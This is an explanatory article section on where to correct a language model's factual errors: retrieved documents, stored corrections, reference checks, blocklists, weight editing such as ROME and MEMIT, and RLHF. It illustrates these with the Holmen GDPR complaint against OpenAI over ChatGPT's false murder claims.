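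The table compares these methods with RLHF for one known error, such as the wrong author in record 0417.

| Method | Speed | Rephrased questions | Side effects | After a change of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the retrieved document | Once the search index updates | Works if the search finds the page and the model follows it | Few, but other pages may still contain the error | The document remains |
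| Insert a stored correction | Immediate | Works if the software matches the question to the correction | A false or irrelevant note can spoil a good answer | The notes remain |
| Check references before display | Immediate, but slows each answer | Works for any wording | Hides some genuine references | The checker remains |
| Block an output | Immediate | Works if the blocked words appear | Also blocks true statements | The blocklist remains |
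| Edit the weights | Fast | Less reliable for related facts | Can damage other abilities | The developer has to edit again |
| RLHF | Slow | Can also improve questions nobody corrected | Can change other answers | The developer has to train again |

### Correcting what the model reads

Suppose the newspaper's archive credits Russell with the line about the map, and its chatbot repeats the error. An editor can correct the archive page in a minute. If the chatbot searches the open web instead, the editor controls only one page among many, and the others may go on crediting Russell.

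Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from*, tested Qwen2.5-7B on questions where every search returned a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one. The model answered 59.2% of the questions correctly. This was a stress test on a small model, and most real searches won't return such an even mix. Still, adding one corrected page may not be enough while wrong ones remain in the search results.

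The system also has to run a search, and ChatGPT doesn't do so for every question. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada noted this in May 2026, in the findings of its joint investigation into ChatGPT with three provincial regulators. Searching does seem to help. The findings include OpenAI's figures for GPT-5-Thinking, whose hallucination rate in biographies of notable people was 3.7% without browsing and 1.0% with it. Those figures may not apply to private individuals, because a search finds much less about them.

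A correction can be stored and reused without relying on a web page. Madaan and colleagues built an early system that does this, MemPrompt, for GPT-3 in 2022. A user might ask for a word "similar to" another, wanting one with a similar meaning, and GPT-3 might give one that sounded similar. When the user pointed out the misunderstanding, MemPrompt saved the request with the user's clarification, then added that clarification to the prompt when a similar request came in. Accuracy rose substantially without retraining, though the users in the experiments were simulated.

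MemPrompt's notes recorded what users meant, on which they are the authority, but users can be wrong about facts. Someone who believes that Russell wrote the line could save that as a correction, and the system would then repeat the mistake to everyone whose question matched. ChatGPT's memory limits this danger by keeping each account's notes separate, but then one user's good correction doesn't help anyone else. A publisher that wants a shared store should fill it only from records that have passed a second review.

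How far a stored correction reaches depends on the matching. Suppose the model makes the old error in 40% of its answers. The software finds the right note for 90% of rephrased questions, and the model follows the note 95% of the time. If the model otherwise errs as often as before, the error remains in

0.40 × (1 − 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.058

or about 6% of answers. Looser matching would find the note more often, but would also insert it into questions where it doesn't belong, such as one about a line that Russell really did write.

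### Checking and blocking what the model writes

A reference check works on the finished answer, so the wording of the question doesn't matter. The software extracts each reference, looks for it in one or more databases, and removes or flags any it can't find. In Topaz and colleagues' test, the check would have removed or flagged the reference in more than half of the responses.

Existing checkers are too unreliable to delete references on their own, since all five that Badalova and Mayr tested flagged many genuine references. They might do better on text straight from a model, which they wouldn't have to extract from a PDF. Even so, adding a label such as "not found in Crossref or OpenAlex" seems safer than silently removing the reference, particularly for older works.

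If the paper is real, the software can also replace the model's version of the authors, year and journal with the database's. This would correct many of the invented coauthors that Topaz and colleagues found, but it would occasionally make a reference worse, because databases contain errors too. This kind of check shows only that the paper exists. Checking whether the paper supports the sentence that cites it is harder, and is the purpose of the citation rewards described earlier.

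Blocking is cruder. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that when someone proves that ChatGPT's output about them is false, it may try to fine-tune the model. If that doesn't work, it adds the person's name to a blocklist. Separate filters then check users' prompts and the model's output for the name, and ChatGPT won't answer if the name appears in either.

This is quick and covers any phrasing that includes the name. But it can miss questions that describe the person without naming them, and can suppress true statements about the person and answers about others with the same name. OpenAI says it can now block a single detail about a public figure and leave the rest of the answer intact.

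Blocking specific phrases does little to stop a model from making things up. A filter could easily catch "Maps and Their Objects", the article that doesn't exist, because those words are unlikely to appear in any other answer. But the model could invent a different title next time, and nobody can list those titles in advance.

### Editing one fact in the weights

Knowledge editing seems to offer the best of both approaches, a permanent change to one fact with no retraining. Two of the best-known methods are ROME and MEMIT, by Meng and colleagues. Both treat a feed-forward layer of the model as a lookup table. The layer's weight matrix W takes in a key, a list of numbers that represents the subject, and turns it into a value that influences what the model writes next. To insert a fact, the software finds the subject's key k and then works out the value v that would lead the model to write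 the new answer. ROME changes the matrix to

W_new = W + (v − Wk) uᵀ / (uᵀk), where u = C⁻¹k

Multiplying W_new by k gives exactly v, so the subject now leads to the new answer. The matrix C summarises the keys in ordinary text, and using it keeps the change to other keys as small as possible. MEMIT makes many edits at once and spreads them over several layers.

For record 0417, a developer could edit the link between the line about the map and its author. The model might then name Korzybski when asked directly but still give Russell's nationality when asked where the author came from. Researchers call an edit's consequences for related facts ripple effects, and a test called RippleEdits measures them. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes the test's six criteria, which include whether the model can combine the new fact with others, recognises the subject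 under another name, and leaves other facts about the subject unchanged.

Using their RippleEdits benchmark, Cohen and colleagues found that editing methods failed to change related facts consistently. Stating the new fact in the prompt scored best, which is an argument for keeping corrections outside the weights. Newer methods edit groups of related facts together. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports that edits made this way carry over better to related facts, but that no finite group can guarantee the right answer for related facts outside it.

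Occasionally a single edit ruins a model. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reproduces a known case in which ROME changes China's location to Antarctica. The model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose 50-fold. The failure occurs when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. ROME's formula has uᵀk in the denominator, so a tiny value produces a huge weight change. In this case, uᵀk and the size of the weight change were both three orders of magnitude outside their normal ranges. Developers can screen for these cases before saving an edit.

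Damage from many successive edits is harder to avoid. *KLOD* (2026) summarises earlier findings that models forget previous edits as new ones accumulate, and that editing can harm reasoning and question answering. AlphaEdit tries to prevent this by allowing only changes Δ that have no effect on a set of protected keys (Δk = 0 for each key k). *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes that this protection is only approximate, because developers estimate what to protect from a limited sample of keys. Each edit can therefore slightly alter other facts, and these changes accumulate.

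Anand made 1,000 successive edits with several methods and then tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. MEMIT lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score only from 62.8% to 60.5%, but it left Mistral-7B at 24.3%. AlphaEdit left Qwen at 27.5%, and an aggressive form of fine-tuning also reduced Mistral to chance. The edits scored 100% in all of these runs, so a developer who tested only the edited facts would have missed the drop in MMLU scores.

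Anand used the methods' published settings but estimated the equivalent of C from 20,000 samples instead of 100,000. Since C protects other facts, the smaller sample may have made the collapses worse. The collapses also don't follow an obvious pattern, as MEMIT worked tolerably on one model but caused another of similar size to collapse.

Editing also made the models worse at using retrieved documents, even for unedited facts. On the test with three conflicting documents, Qwen's accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.4% after MEMIT. A gentler form of fine-tuning left the MMLU score unchanged, but accuracy with the documents still fell to 47.1%. The paper's title says this happens without a loss of accuracy, which is true of MMLU for the gentler method, but the model's perplexity nearly tripled. If the result holds for larger models, a developer who uses edits for some corrections could undermine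 retrieval for the others.

Other ways of putting facts into the weights do less harm. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) trains the model on stories that place each new fact in context. Over five successive batches, performance on earlier batches declined only modestly, and MMLU scores didn't fall. But this method is closer to ordinary training than to ROME's single calculation, so it loses some of the speed that makes editing attractive.

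### The Holmen complaint

When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen from Trondheim in Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. All of this was false, and nobody has ever accused him of a crime. But the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, which made the false story more believable and tied it clearly to him.

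When Holmen complained to OpenAI, he received a template reply. On 20 March 2025 noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, took the case to Datatilsynet, the Norwegian data protection authority. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model so that it produces accurate results about him. It also asked the authority to restrict the use of his data during the investigation, and suggested a fine.

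By then ChatGPT already gave a different answer. OpenAI told the BBC that the case concerned an earlier version and that it had since updated its models (*Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*). ChatGPT now searched the web when asked who a person was, and noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) confirms that it had stopped calling Holmen a murderer. In a test of the same question described in Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb*, ChatGPT mentioned people called Arve Holmen with links to Norwegian businesses and said it wasn't certain whether they were the same person. The published accounts describe a general change to the product, with no sign that OpenAI retrained the model to correct this error.

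noyb argues that this isn't enough, because the false information may still be inside the model and only complete retraining could guarantee its removal. It is right that a search protects Holmen only when the search runs. Without it, the same model might write a similar story again. It is less clear that there is anything to delete. As Kalai and colleagues' birthday argument showed, a model can produce a false statement that it never read. The weights may contain no record of a murder, only a tendency to fill in a stranger's biography with the sort of event that gets people into the news.

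Where to make a correction is also a legal question under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate, and whoever processes it must take every reasonable step to erase or rectify errors without delay. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. If these duties apply only to what ChatGPT displays, a search or a filter could be enough. If they also apply to the weights, hiding the false statement leaves the violation in place, which is noyb's position. Blocking an answer also isn't rectification in the ordinary sense, because the person asked for a true answer and gets none.

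An even earlier question is whether every invented statement about an identifiable person counts as personal data. Jansen raised it in October 2026 in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, and the article's summary says the answer depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. Holmen's case looks strong on that test, because ChatGPT presented the story as fact.

noyb's first complaint against OpenAI, in April 2024, concerned a public figure's date of birth. OpenAI said then that it could block the date in answers to certain prompts but couldn't correct it. In a separate case about access to training data, the Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) explains part of the difficulty. OpenAI told the complainant that it has no index for finding everything about one person in its training data. It offered to filter that person's verified details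 out of future training runs. The Commission, which is Ireland's regulator, closed the file after the complainant stopped replying, so it never ruled on whether this was adequate.

The Canadian findings are the clearest official assessment of this approach so far. OpenAI told the regulators that after a correction request, it can now steer its models to search the web whenever someone asks about that person. The federal commissioner accepted this, together with OpenAI's other measures, as an adequate way to correct personal information, and agreed that it may be almost impossible to guarantee that a false statement never returns. But the commissioner relied on OpenAI's description and reported no test of how often the measure works. OpenAI also acts only if it can verify that the information belongs to the person making the request. Canada's federal law requires data to be as accurate as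 its purpose demands, so the finding is a poor guide to what a European regulator will decide.

Norway passed Holmen's complaint to the Irish Data Protection Commission, which was the lead authority by 30 June 2025. In autumn 2026, noyb still listed the complaint as pending, with no entry after June 2025. It also listed the 2024 complaint, which went from Austria to the same regulator, as pending.

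### Choosing where to put a correction

The correction of a single wrong fact belongs in an external store, as a corrected document or a verified note that the software inserts into the prompt. It takes effect at once, a reviewer can inspect or withdraw it, and it survives a change of model. Kaplan and colleagues found that putting many such corrections into the weights can make the model less accurate about similar facts. If the false statement could seriously harm someone, the developer can block it while looking for a better fix.

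The case for a store is even stronger when the fact changes. If a model has learned the name of a country's president through training, the developer will have to train it again when a new president takes office, whereas an editor would only have to update one entry in the store.

Training is better suited to correcting a habit, such as inventing references or details of private people's lives, because no external store can list every case. Training that rewards abstaining over answering wrongly can carry over to questions that no reviewer has seen. However, the model may also abstain from some questions it would have answered correctly, and later training may weaken the effect. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, similarly distinguish mitigation, which repairs output after the model has written it, from prevention, which changes the data or the training. References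 are still worth checking after such training, because the model will still invent some.

Many errors need both a correction outside the weights and training. In record 0417, Korzybski's name should go into the store, while the made-up article is a reason to train the model not to invent sources. A search or a block can stop the false story about Holmen, but only training can make the model less likely to invent crimes when other strangers ask about themselves.
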